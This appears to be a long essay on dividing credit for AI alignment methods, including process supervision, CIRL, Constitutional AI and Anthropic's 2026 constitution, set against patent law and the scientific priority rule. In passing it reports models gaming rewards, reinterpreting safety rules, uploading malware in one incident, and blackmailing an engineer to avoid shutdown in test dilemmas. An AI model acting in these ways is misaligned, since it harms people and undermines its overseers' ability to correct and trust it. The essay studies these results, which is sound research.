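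The team tested the result on 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended, and paid two labellers to read each one. On a scale of 1 to 7, just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received the same scores, but on average they were much better than the model's. The model's summaries beat those of a model trained only by imitation, and the system set a record on BookSum, a standard test of book summarisation.

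Some of the errors came from dividing the book into passages. In *Pride and Prejudice* a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only a short passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A detail that matters only later, as in a mystery novel, may be left out of the first round of summaries. Training on all levels of the process worked no better than training on the first few passages and one summary of them, perhaps because errors accumulate from one level to the next.

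Wu and colleagues called their approach "a specific instantiation of iterated amplification", with some exceptions. A fixed program split the task, so neither a person nor the model had to work out how to divide it. They also never trained a single model to summarize a whole book directly, a step that would have turned the team's combined work into the model's own ability.

The book system meets the definition of a working method, but it could be counted under several proposals. Wu and colleagues said it was equally a form of recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and others had proposed in 2018. In that method, models help people evaluate other models. Most of the training procedure was RLHF. Christiano and Leike managed the team, so proposers of both amplification and recursive reward modelling helped build the system.

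### The case for supervising process

Process supervision rewards a model for each step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for process supervision in *Supervise process, not outcomes*, published by the machine-learning lab Ought in 2022. They pointed out that people often trust a result because of how somebody reached it. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and plan, although nobody had watched a similar telescope do it.

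Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons for training AI systems on the quality of each step rather than on results. For some important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, results arrive too late to train on. And a capable system that learns from results may find ways to make them look good, for example by corrupting whatever measures them. A system trained on its steps gains nothing from this if whoever judges the steps doesn't look at the results.

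Stuhlmüller and Byun expected strong pressure to train systems on outcomes instead. Developers can almost always improve a score by training the whole system directly on it, but the system's parts then no longer have separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones. They suggested that a process-based system might reject changes that made it harder to understand, but one commenter doubted that the people maintaining it would ever add such a rule.

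Ought also designed its research assistant, Elicit, around supervised reasoning steps. It therefore both proposed the method and built with it, although later researchers rely on experiments from DeepMind and OpenAI.

### Whether the experimenters had the idea independently

The first of those experiments followed seven months after the post. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) cited Stuhlmüller and Byun for an earlier use of the distinction between process and outcomes. They claimed only that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first empirical paper to discuss it.

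The credits in the original post show an overlap between the group that proposed the method and the group that built it. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote in the Alignment Forum version that "there are almost no new ideas here", and Ought credited any new ideas primarily to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. Uesato, the lead experimenter, had also commented on a draft of the post, and he cited it in his own work.

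Other evidence also links process supervision to Christiano. *Thoughts on process based supervision* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who discussed the idea in an essay on aligning advanced AI, said he got it mainly from Christiano. Uesato and colleagues described their work as extending the results of iterated amplification to natural language, and one of the co-authors, Geoffrey Irving, had proposed the debate method jointly with Christiano. A tally based only on the citation would give Ought sole credit for the proposal, which is more than Ought claimed.

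Training on individual steps predates these proposals. Uesato and colleagues point to programs from 2015 onwards that learned tasks such as sorting by imitating each step of a correct procedure. As with learning from human preferences, the technique came from earlier machine learning, and people concerned with AI safety contributed a reason for using it on advanced systems.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who ran the larger experiment in 2023, did not reach the idea independently either. They too cited the Ought post, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* lists the DeepMind paper as its first reference.

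### What the two experiments found

Uesato and colleagues used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correct answer rested on faulty reasoning. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. A model trained only on final answers gave the correct answer, 12, but its reasoning included the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

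They trained two kinds of reward model. For the process version, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 labels for individual steps. The outcome version was trained only on whether each solution ended in the right answer. At test time the language model generated 96 solutions to each problem, and the team chose among them either by majority vote or with a reward model.

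| Training of the language model | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for correct final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
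| Imitated human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Process feedback made a large difference to the reasoning but little to the answers. The reasoning figures are noisy, though. The 3.5% error rate would be 0.5% if both raters had to find a mistake and 6.5% if one was enough.

The team also found, to its surprise, that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human labels for steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning with this reward model, using no human solutions beyond a few examples in the prompt, reduced faulty reasoning to 5.5%. Recognising a bad step is probably easier for a model than working out the final answer, and in mathematics bad steps usually lead to wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not hold outside mathematics. A model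 that manipulates its users, for example, may get better ratings as a result.

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and gathered 800,000 human labels for individual steps, about 80 times as many. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), the method solved 78% of the test questions, substantially more than the same approach with outcome supervision.

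This time process supervision also produced better answers. The harder problems and the much larger set of labels probably explain the difference from the DeepMind result. The OpenAI experiment made process supervision a working method for mathematics, because the method beat a stated baseline on a realistic task. OpenAI also released a dataset for other researchers, a contribution to implementation that no proposal could have supplied.

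### What later reasoning models kept

Paying experts to label every step is expensive, so researchers soon automated the labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual technique. A program takes a partial solution, has a model finish it several times, and scores the latest step by how often the finished solutions reach the right answer. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) used eight attempts, so a step scores 0.75 if six of them succeed.

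Automating the scores changed what the reward measures. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted someone to judge whether a step was the right thing to do, without looking at the result. The automatic score estimates the chance that a correct result will follow, which is what an outcome-supervised reward model learns to predict, in Uesato and colleagues' terms. The newer systems still score individual steps, but the main safety argument for doing so no longer applies, nor do they offer a way to train on tasks whose results nobody can check.

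Some recent work is closer to the original proposal. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses problems written in symbols, so a program can check whether each step follows validly from the steps before it and label it accordingly. Its reward model then chooses among eight candidate answers, scoring each by its weakest step. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* uses step scores to find the weakest point in a solution and has the model rewrite everything from there.

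Both of these uses come after the model has been trained. Using step scores as the main reward during training is riskier. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on them can learn to exploit the reward model's errors without reasoning any better. Ought had hoped process supervision would prevent this, but it assumed a judge who understands each step, and a learned reward model only approximates such a judge.

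It is also unclear whether process supervision works far beyond the problems in the original experiments. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that step-level reward models typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, where asking a language model to criticise each step works better. OpenAI left open in 2023 whether process supervision carries over to medicine or law, where mistakes are less clear-cut, and *FindTheFlaws* still treated the question as open in 2025.

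Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is usually a form of outcome supervision, which Ought argued against. But the leading companies may use more process supervision than the published research suggests.

### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) was the earliest of the three proposals and came from a university. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) while working in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science. They wanted to define mathematically the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's.

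If a robot used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to copy the reward of a person who makes coffee every morning, it would learn to want coffee for itself. It should learn instead that the person wants coffee. The technique also assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee will go slowly, explain things and show it where the spare supplies are.

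CIRL is a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their actions and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, although both know how likely each value was at the outset. They act at the same time and see each other's actions. The best pair of strategies earns the most reward on average over time, so the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human to teach it, without anyone programming either behaviour.

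Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human first makes two items, in any mixture of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If they make p paperclips and q staples, the reward for those items is

R = θp + (1 − θ)q

where θ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that all values of θ are equally likely, and that the robot assumes the human simply makes whatever they like best. If it sees two paperclips, it concludes that θ is somewhere above 0.5, or 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that the human is indifferent and makes 50 of each.

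Now let θ be 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips.

| Human makes | Reward | Robot makes | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.80 | 47.84 |
| 1 paperclip, 1 staple | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human does better by giving up 0.04 to send a more accurate signal, and the same holds for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that behaving like an expert acting alone is not always the best way to teach a robot, even if the robot expects that behavior. They confirmed this in a small simulated navigation task.

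The 2016 paper made the best strategies much easier to find by reducing the game to a standard planning problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information, but the calculation was still impractical for all but small cases. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found an exponentially faster calculation and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. They described this as scaling CIRL to "non-trivial problems", which suggests that the earlier problems had been very small. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell were co-authors, so the proposers did much of this work themselves.

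### Whether CIRL earns credit for RLHF

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) remarks that its method could be seen as a specific instance of CIRL, which had appeared a year earlier, in which the human can act only by stating preferences. That method, now known as RLHF, became one of the most widely used alignment methods. If proposing a framework earns credit for specific instances of it, the researchers who proposed CIRL have a claim to some of the credit for RLHF.

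The claim is weak, because a general framework also covers methods that predate it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the robot in their game should use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from around 2000, if the human demonstrates like an expert. Nobody would credit their 2016 paper with inventing that method. Preference-based reinforcement learning, which existed by 2012, would also fit the framework despite predating it.

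The 2017 algorithm also lacks what was new in CIRL. Most of the judges on the benchmark tasks did not know how the algorithm worked, so they could not adapt their answers to teach it. The agent also did not account for its uncertainty about what people wanted. Its selection of questions resembles the active learning in CIRL, but Akrour's method had included something similar in 2012.

CIRL therefore seems to deserve no credit for implementing RLHF and little or none for proposing it. It deserves credit for stating the problem precisely and for the result about teaching. Economists might claim some of that credit, since they had long studied the principal–agent problem, in which an employer sets incentives for an employee who knows things the employer does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cited this research but stressed that employees have desires of their own, while a robot goes wrong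 only because its designer cannot state the correct reward.

### The selection problem

In a tally of alignment methods, the choice of which methods to include can matter as much as the rule for dividing credit.

| Proposal | Furthest stage reached as proposed | What later researchers built or kept |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | First demonstration, on toy tasks | Models that help people judge larger tasks, for book summaries |
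| Process supervision | Working method, in mathematics | Rewards for steps, often with automatic labels based on outcomes |
| CIRL | First demonstration, on small problems | A general description that also fits RLHF |

If only working methods count, process supervision is the only one of the three proposals that gets credit. The book-summarising system would still count, but probably as an example of RLHF, so amplification's contribution to it would go unrecognised.

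Such a list also depends heavily on its date. A similar list of medicines would have left out penicillin in 1935, and a list of alignment methods would have left out debate in 2024. An idea may be missing because it fails or because nobody with enough computing power has tried it, and the count does not distinguish between the two. This probably favours proposals from people inside large AI companies, who can test their own ideas or persuade a colleague to do so.

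Counting every proposal creates the opposite problem. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that many of its entries build on iterated amplification. One of them trains a model to imitate a person who is using the model, and has that person inspect the model during training with its help. If each variant counts as a method, amplification is counted several times, although nobody had shown that even the basic version worked with people on a realistic task. Merging the variants avoids this, but then somebody has to decide how different two proposals must be to count separately.

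A longer list would also tend to favour fields whose members write proposals without building systems, since an essay costs far less than a training run. The three proposals here don't show this effect, because computer scientists and machine-learning researchers did nearly all the work of both proposing and building. The effect would matter more for proposals from philosophy, economics or law, which a list of working methods is likely to leave out entirely. If the list recorded the stage each proposal had reached and gave a separate total for each stage, readers could at least see how many entries are still only ideas.

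## AI feedback guided by written principles: one team in both roles

Constitutional AI trains a language model to avoid harmful answers by having a model judge answers against a short list of written principles, the "constitution". Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed the method and made it work in the same paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022). Unlike with debate, there is no separate team of builders to share the credit. Someone also had to write the principles, which is a different job from inventing or building the method.

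### Critique and revision

Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained with ordinary RLHF, often refused to discuss sensitive subjects because the crowdworkers who compared its answers had rewarded evasion. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would respond to a harmful request by explaining its objections. They also wanted to replace human labels on harmfulness with a page of principles that anyone could read, since nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out what a model will learn from them.

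The first stage starts from an assistant trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it will also help with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

1. The assistant recommends an app for the purpose.
2. A program picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the assistant to point out how its answer is harmful. The assistant writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
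3. The program asks for a new version without the harmful content. The assistant now advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.
5. A pre-trained model learns to give the revised answers when it sees only the original request.

Bai and colleagues did this for about 183,000 requests. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model generated the rest. The training data also included the assistant's answers to ordinary requests, so that the new model would stay helpful. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate, and large models produced almost equally harmless revisions without them.

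### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

The second stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which is RLHF with a model in place of the human judge. For the same wifi request, it works as follows:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers. Suppose that answer A explains why it won't help and suggests asking the neighbour for the password, while answer B is a curt refusal.
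2. A separate feedback model reads the request, both answers and a randomly chosen principle. One of the principles favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The program looks up how probable the feedback model finds each choice and rescales the two numbers to add up to 1. Suppose the result is 75% for A and 25% for B.
4. A reward model trains on these percentages, together with human judgments of helpfulness.
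5. The model from the first stage trains on the reward model's scores, as in RLHF.

Recording 75% instead of a simple win for A limits how far training pushes the two scores apart. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75% preference corresponds to a gap of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, so training stops widening the gap there. With a 100% label, training would keep widening it indefinitely. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the graded labels. When they let the feedback model reason before choosing, its percentages were almost always close to 0 or 100, so they limited them to between 40 and 60, which keeps the gap below about 0.4. Without the limit, the trained model learned to give more extreme answers.

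The reward model learned from 182,831 AI judgments about harmlessness and 135,296 human judgments about helpfulness, so the method replaced human judges only for harmlessness.

### The comparison with RLHF

To compare the models, crowdworkers held conversations in which two models answered each message and the crowdworker chose the better answer. The team calculated Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, from 10,274 choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness.

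Two RLHF models served as baselines, one trained only to be helpful and the other trained to be harmless as well. After the first stage, the new model was less helpful than both. It was less harmful than the helpful-only baseline but more harmful than the other. After the second stage, it was less harmful than both, overall and at any given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive.

The test somewhat favoured the new method. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were harmless. The second baseline was trained on older labels, collected without that instruction, which probably rewarded evasion. The researchers suspected that its harmlessness score fell late in training because it had become more evasive. A fairer baseline would have been trained on new human labels collected under the same instruction. The result still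 shows that AI judgments could replace human ones without making the assistant more harmful.

With too much training, the model became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Google DeepMind's debate training later reduced the problem of a model learning what gets high scores from an AI judge.

Constitutional AI still meets the definition of a working method, because it was used to train a 52-billion-parameter assistant for realistic conversations and beat a stated baseline. Anthropic began training its Claude models with the method in 2023.

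### Earlier critiques and earlier rules

Parts of the method came from earlier work. Bai and colleagues described their work as an extension of RLHF and kept most of its pipeline. They called their first stage "very similar" to methods by Zhao, Scheurer, Saunders and their colleagues, in which models criticised their own output or learned from feedback in ordinary language. They also wrote that their principles resembled the rules of Sparrow, a chatbot that Glaese and colleagues had described earlier in 2022. Sparrow's developers had divided harmlessness into separate areas, each with its own rule.

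The second stage is more plausibly new. It used the written principles to produce the preference labels, so changing a sentence in the principles could change what the model learned without anyone collecting new labels. Bai and colleagues thanked Paul Christiano for discussions and cited amplification and debate as earlier proposals for using AI to help supervise AI, but neither proposal included this procedure.

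If credit went strictly to whoever proposed an idea first, Zhao, Scheurer and Saunders would therefore get part of it for the first stage. Anthropic would get most of the credit whether it went to the proposers or the builders. The outside group also overlaps with Anthropic's, since Ethan Perez co-wrote both Scheurer's paper and *Constitutional AI*.

### Dividing the credit within the team

The choice matters more among the paper's 51 authors, who described their contributions in unusual detail. Jared Kaplan came up with the main ideas, discussed them with Yuntao Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath, and ran some of the first experiments. Bai developed the method further and designed and ran most of the paper's experiments. Askell helped develop the initial experiments, Kadavath built one of the project's main software tools, and Sandipan Kundu worked on the harmlessness scores and the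 automatic writing of requests.

Kaplan gets the largest share of the credit for the idea, and Bai gets the largest share for making it work. Counting only first authors would credit Bai, who is listed first, and leave out Kaplan, who is listed last. Their roles overlapped somewhat, because Kaplan also ran experiments and Bai took part in the first discussions.

The statement also credits people for managing the computing cluster and supporting human data collection, but nobody for writing the principles. Bai and colleagues say only that they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and that a larger group should redevelop such principles in future. They evidently regarded the wording as part of the experimental setup that others could improve later.

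### Specification as a third contribution

Writing the principles is specification, which means deciding how the trained system should behave and putting that decision into words. Every method that learns from judgments needs some specification. OpenAI's researchers wrote one in 2019 when they told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries, but they forgot to mention copying. In RLHF the specification reaches the model only through the labels, whereas Constitutional AI uses the written text directly in training, which makes the writers' role easier to see.

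How much credit the people who wrote the principles deserve depends partly on how much the wording matters, and the early evidence was mixed. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the revisions were. But when the trained model was too preachy, they rewrote some principles to discourage this, and its behaviour seemed to improve, though they judged this by reading samples and did not measure it.

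Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, reduced the constitution to a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Their largest models still became harmless assistants and expressed no desire for power, though more detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms. A single principle could have this effect because the model had already learned something about what is good for humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a model takes the meaning of a vague principle from its training data and may favour whichever perspectives are most common there. Whoever writes such a short constitution therefore specifies very little, and the people who wrote the training data supply most of its meaning.

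Other researchers have treated the choice of principles as a research problem. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical selection procedure and 300 conversations to narrow 58 principles from Anthropic to 15, then trained a model on those. This work also contributed to specification, though it required data analysis more than moral argument.

### Who wrote the 2026 constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with an 84-page document that explains what the company wants from Claude and why. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, mark Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors on the title page. The acknowledgements in the online edition, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, divide the work more finely:

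- Askell wrote most of the text and led its development.
- Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on honesty, good values and concentrations of power, and took the lead in revising the autumn 2025 draft.
- Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature and psychology.
- Kaplan helped to set the document's direction and to think through how Claude would learn to follow it.
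- Holden Karnofsky gave feedback throughout and helped to coordinate the release.

Both lead authors come from philosophy. Valentine (2026) reports in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that Askell studied philosophy at Oxford and at New York University, where she took her PhD, and then worked as a research scientist at OpenAI. Sibarium (2026) calls Carlsmith a philosopher in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*. The seventeen outside commenters included the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and a Catholic bishop, Paul Tighe. Several Claude models wrote first drafts of some passages and are listed as authors on the title page.

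Anthropic thanks the people who train Claude on the constitution, and says that their work "brings the constitution to life", but does not name them there. The records of 2022 and 2026 are thus almost opposites:

| Contribution | 2022 paper | 2026 constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | Nobody named | Askell, Carlsmith and others, often by section |
| Training the model | Named individuals, often by task | Thanked as a group |

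Anyone who counted contributors from only one of these documents would miss a whole kind of work.

### How Anthropic uses the text

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that Claude uses the constitution to generate several kinds of training data, including documents about the constitution, conversations in which it is relevant, and rankings of possible answers. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, considers creating and grading training data a more important use of the constitution than instructing the model. Some outside evidence suggests that the text was used in training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce such a document before Anthropic published it. The document was not in the model's standing instructions, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in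 training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model in three steps. The model first trains on documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. It then learns from conversations that show good answers to difficult questions, and finally goes through reinforcement learning in varied situations.

The researchers tested the first two steps on fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical problem. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. The average rate of misconduct on three kinds of dilemma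 fell from 22% to about 1%. Without the rewriting, it fell only to 19%.

The rewriting step closely resembles the first stage of the 2022 method, but uses a section of a long document instead of a one-sentence principle. Its success is therefore evidence for both Kaplan and Bai's procedure and Askell and Carlsmith's text. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with a different constitution, so they cannot tell how much each contributed.

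Training a model on a text also does not guarantee that the model will follow it. The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) quotes Neerav Kingsland of the company's internal think tank, who would not say that Claude follows the constitution "100 percent of the time". In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library. The constitution arguably forbade this outright, which would make the incident a failure of training rather than of writing.

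### Did the writers originate part of the method?

One answer is that the writers supplied content for a method that already existed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide good evidence for this. They wrote two specifications that justified the same cheese preferences differently, one by affordability and the other by American culture. They trained one copy of a small model on documents about each specification, then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The affordability copy then preferred cheaper items in other areas, such as art and transport, while the American culture copy took more pro-American positions on political questions.

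The text determined what each model learned, so specification can matter a great deal. But the training procedure was the same for both texts, and writing the one about affordability did not amount to inventing a way of training models. By this reasoning, Askell and Carlsmith's text sets out what a model should learn, roughly as a syllabus does for students, but is not itself a training method.

The other answer is that they changed the method by changing the kind of text it uses. The constitution argues that a model will handle unfamiliar situations better if it learns the reasons for a rule than if it learns the rule alone. This claim about how training works is definite enough for others to test.

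Li and colleagues tested it with three specifications built on the same five rules. One had only the rules, another added explanations, and a third added detailed subrules of about the same total length. Both additions reduced misconduct. The researchers also counted how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful act:

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
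| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations helped more than subrules on this measure, which supports the writers' argument. But the evidence is limited to two fairly small models and a specification much narrower than Anthropic's. Subrules also worked, so the results do not show that a good constitution has to consist mainly of reasons.

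The first answer therefore seems right about most of the document's content, and the second about its form. A sentence on how Claude should treat a user's private information specifies behaviour, but the decision to explain such sentences is a small original contribution. The two lead authors cannot claim all the credit for it, because Kaplan helped set the direction and work out how Claude would learn from the text. Philosophical training probably helped, though, since Li and colleagues remark that developers have settled such choices largely "through philosophical argument".

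Askell also has a claim to credit that does not depend on the constitution. She took part in the discussions that led to the 2022 method and helped develop its first experiments, so a philosopher was among its originators even if writing principles does not count as a contribution. Carlsmith has no such claim, so his credit depends almost entirely on whether specification counts.

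## Rules for dividing credit between proposer and builder

Whether writing a constitution earns credit depends on the rule for awarding it, as it does for most other work on alignment methods. Patent law, scientific custom and academic publishing each have a rule. Nobody designed these rules for alignment research, but applying them to alignment methods shows where they disagree.

United States patent law separates conception from reduction to practice. Conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Reduction to practice means either making the invention and showing that it works for its purpose, or filing a patent application that describes it fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it. Only people who contribute to the conception are inventors, so someone who only builds and tests another person's invention is not one, however difficult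 the work.

Conception is similar to origination but has a higher standard. An originator's idea only has to be definite enough for someone else to try to build it, while a conception is complete only when someone with ordinary skill could do the rest.

### An HIV drug and a gene

The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, applied this standard to the HIV drug AZT in Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr (1994). The chemist Jerome Horwitz first made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. Twenty years later, scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome found that it acted against two mouse viruses from the same broad family as HIV, and thought it might treat people with AIDS.

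Burroughs Wellcome could not run tests with live HIV, so it sent a sample of AZT to Samuel Broder and Hiroaki Mitsuya at the National Institutes of Health. Mitsuya had developed a line of human cells that suited the test, and in February 1985 they found that AZT protected those cells from the virus. The company had drafted a patent application for using AZT against HIV before it heard the result.

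The company's patents named only its own scientists. Barr Laboratories, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that Broder and Mitsuya were inventors too. The court rejected this argument for five of the six patents, holding that inventors need not know that their idea will work, because finding out is part of reduction to practice. The draft application showed that the company's scientists already had a definite idea, which the government scientists then confirmed. The court sent the sixth patent, on using AZT to raise patients' counts of certain immune cells, back to the trial court.

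The same court had reached a different result in Amgen v. Chugai (1991), about the gene for erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. In 1981 Edward Fritsch of Genetics Institute had a plan to find the gene with two sets of DNA probes. Fu-Kuen Lin of Amgen isolated it first, in 1983. Amgen's opponents argued that Fritsch had conceived the invention first.

The court held that Fritsch had not conceived of the gene. He had a goal and a promising way to reach it, but he did not know the gene's sequence and could not describe the gene in any other way that set it apart. Nobody could conceive of this gene until somebody had isolated it, so Lin's conception and reduction to practice happened at the same time.

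### What the two decisions imply for debate

The reasoning in Barr favours the people who proposed debate. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei described its players, turns, judge, scoring and training by self-play. They did not know whether the method would work with real arguments, but under Barr they did not need to. The teams that later tested debate on reading-comprehension questions would be in Broder and Mitsuya's position.

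The 2026 training experiment at Google DeepMind is a harder case. The court in Barr also said that a conception is incomplete if later failures reveal too much uncertainty about what the invention is. Training collapsed until the DeepMind team limited the length of critiques. That limit alone looks like ordinary engineering, especially since the 2018 proposal already called for short statements. But the team also replaced two symmetrical debaters with a solver and a critic, which changed the idea itself and gives some reason to apply the exception.

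Amgen fits debate training loosely at best. A gene's sequence is a fact about nature that Fritsch could not have guessed, whereas anyone can write down the steps of a training procedure before trying it. So although nobody had a stable version of debate training until somebody ran one, the decision is weak support for giving the builders all the credit. It does support the narrower claim that the proposers cannot say they invented the particular arrangement that made training stable, because in 2018 they wanted stable training but could not yet describe it.

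Patent lawyers handle such mixtures by dividing a patent into numbered claims, each of which can have different inventors. The claim "train two AI systems to argue before a judge who decides which of them earns the reward" would belong to the 2018 team. A claim that specified a solver, a critic trained with it and a limit on the critic's words would belong at least partly to the DeepMind team. Dividing a method this way seems more accurate than asking who invented debate as a whole.

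Patent law decides who counts as an inventor but leaves the size of each inventor's contribution to private contracts. By default, someone who contributed to a single claim co-owns the entire patent and has the same right to use it as the person who conceived everything else.

The AZT case also bears on learning from human preferences. Burroughs Wellcome's patents covered a new use for a known compound, and Horwitz, who first made the compound, was not an inventor of that use. Akrour and the other early researchers resemble Horwitz, while Christiano, who proposed learning from human judgments as protection against dangerous AI, is closer to the company's scientists. This comparison gives Christiano somewhat too much credit, because treating infection with one virus is a much more specific use than making advanced AI safe, and researchers could test it in a cell culture within weeks.

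### The priority rule

Scientists mostly follow a simpler custom, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever made it first. In 1957, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists fight over priority because their profession rewards originality, and because recognition is nearly the only property they keep in a discovery once they publish it. Friends and compatriots with nothing to gain often pursued these disputes on a discoverer's behalf, so vanity could not be the whole explanation.

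The philosopher Michael Strevens asked in 2003 why the first discoverer should get all the credit and the runner-up none. He argued that a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, so this rule rewards researchers roughly according to the benefit they bring, which steers them towards projects where an additional researcher is useful.

Suppose that laboratory A has an 80% chance of finding a result and laboratory B a 50% chance, that their chances are independent, and that A always finishes first if both succeed. If every success earned credit, researchers at B would get it half of the time. Under the priority rule, which credits only the first to finish, they get it only when A fails and B succeeds, which happens 20% × 50% = 10% of the time. B also raises society's chance of getting the result by 10 percentage points, from 80% to 90%. Researchers who care about credit will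 therefore join B only if that small addition is worth their time.

This defence of the priority rule concerns rivals racing to the same result. A builder starts from where the proposer stopped, so the two are not rivals in that sense. Someone must decide what the discovery was before the rule can divide credit between them.

Astronomers faced this choice with Neptune. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in Uranus's orbit to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and wrote to Johann Galle in Berlin. Galle found it within a degree of that position on the night the letter arrived. People usually name Le Verrier as the discoverer, although Galle was the first to knowingly see Neptune. But Le Verrier's prediction was so precise that Galle needed little skill to find the planet, whereas the debate proposal left far more work for its builders.

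The choice also affects what researchers will want to work on. If all the credit goes to whoever publishes a proposal, researchers have little reason to spend years finding out why it fails in training, but if it all goes to the first working method, a researcher with a good idea and no computers has a reason to keep the idea secret until an employer provides them. Strevens's argument about social benefit seems to favour the working method, since an untested proposal protects nobody. But the 2018 paper on debate was also beneficial, because it let researchers at other institutions start testing the idea before its authors had built anything.

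### Listing roles without ranking them

Many academic journals now ask researchers to state what each of them did. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, gives them 14 standard roles to choose from. Researchers can have more than one role and can share roles. The taxonomy grew out of a 2012 workshop held by Harvard University and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity.

The authors of Constitutional AI wrote their contribution statement in ordinary prose, but most of it translates easily:

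| CRediT role | What it covers | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas and overall aims | Kaplan, in discussion with Bai, Askell and Kadavath |
| Methodology | Designing the method | Bai, with Askell's help on the first experiments |
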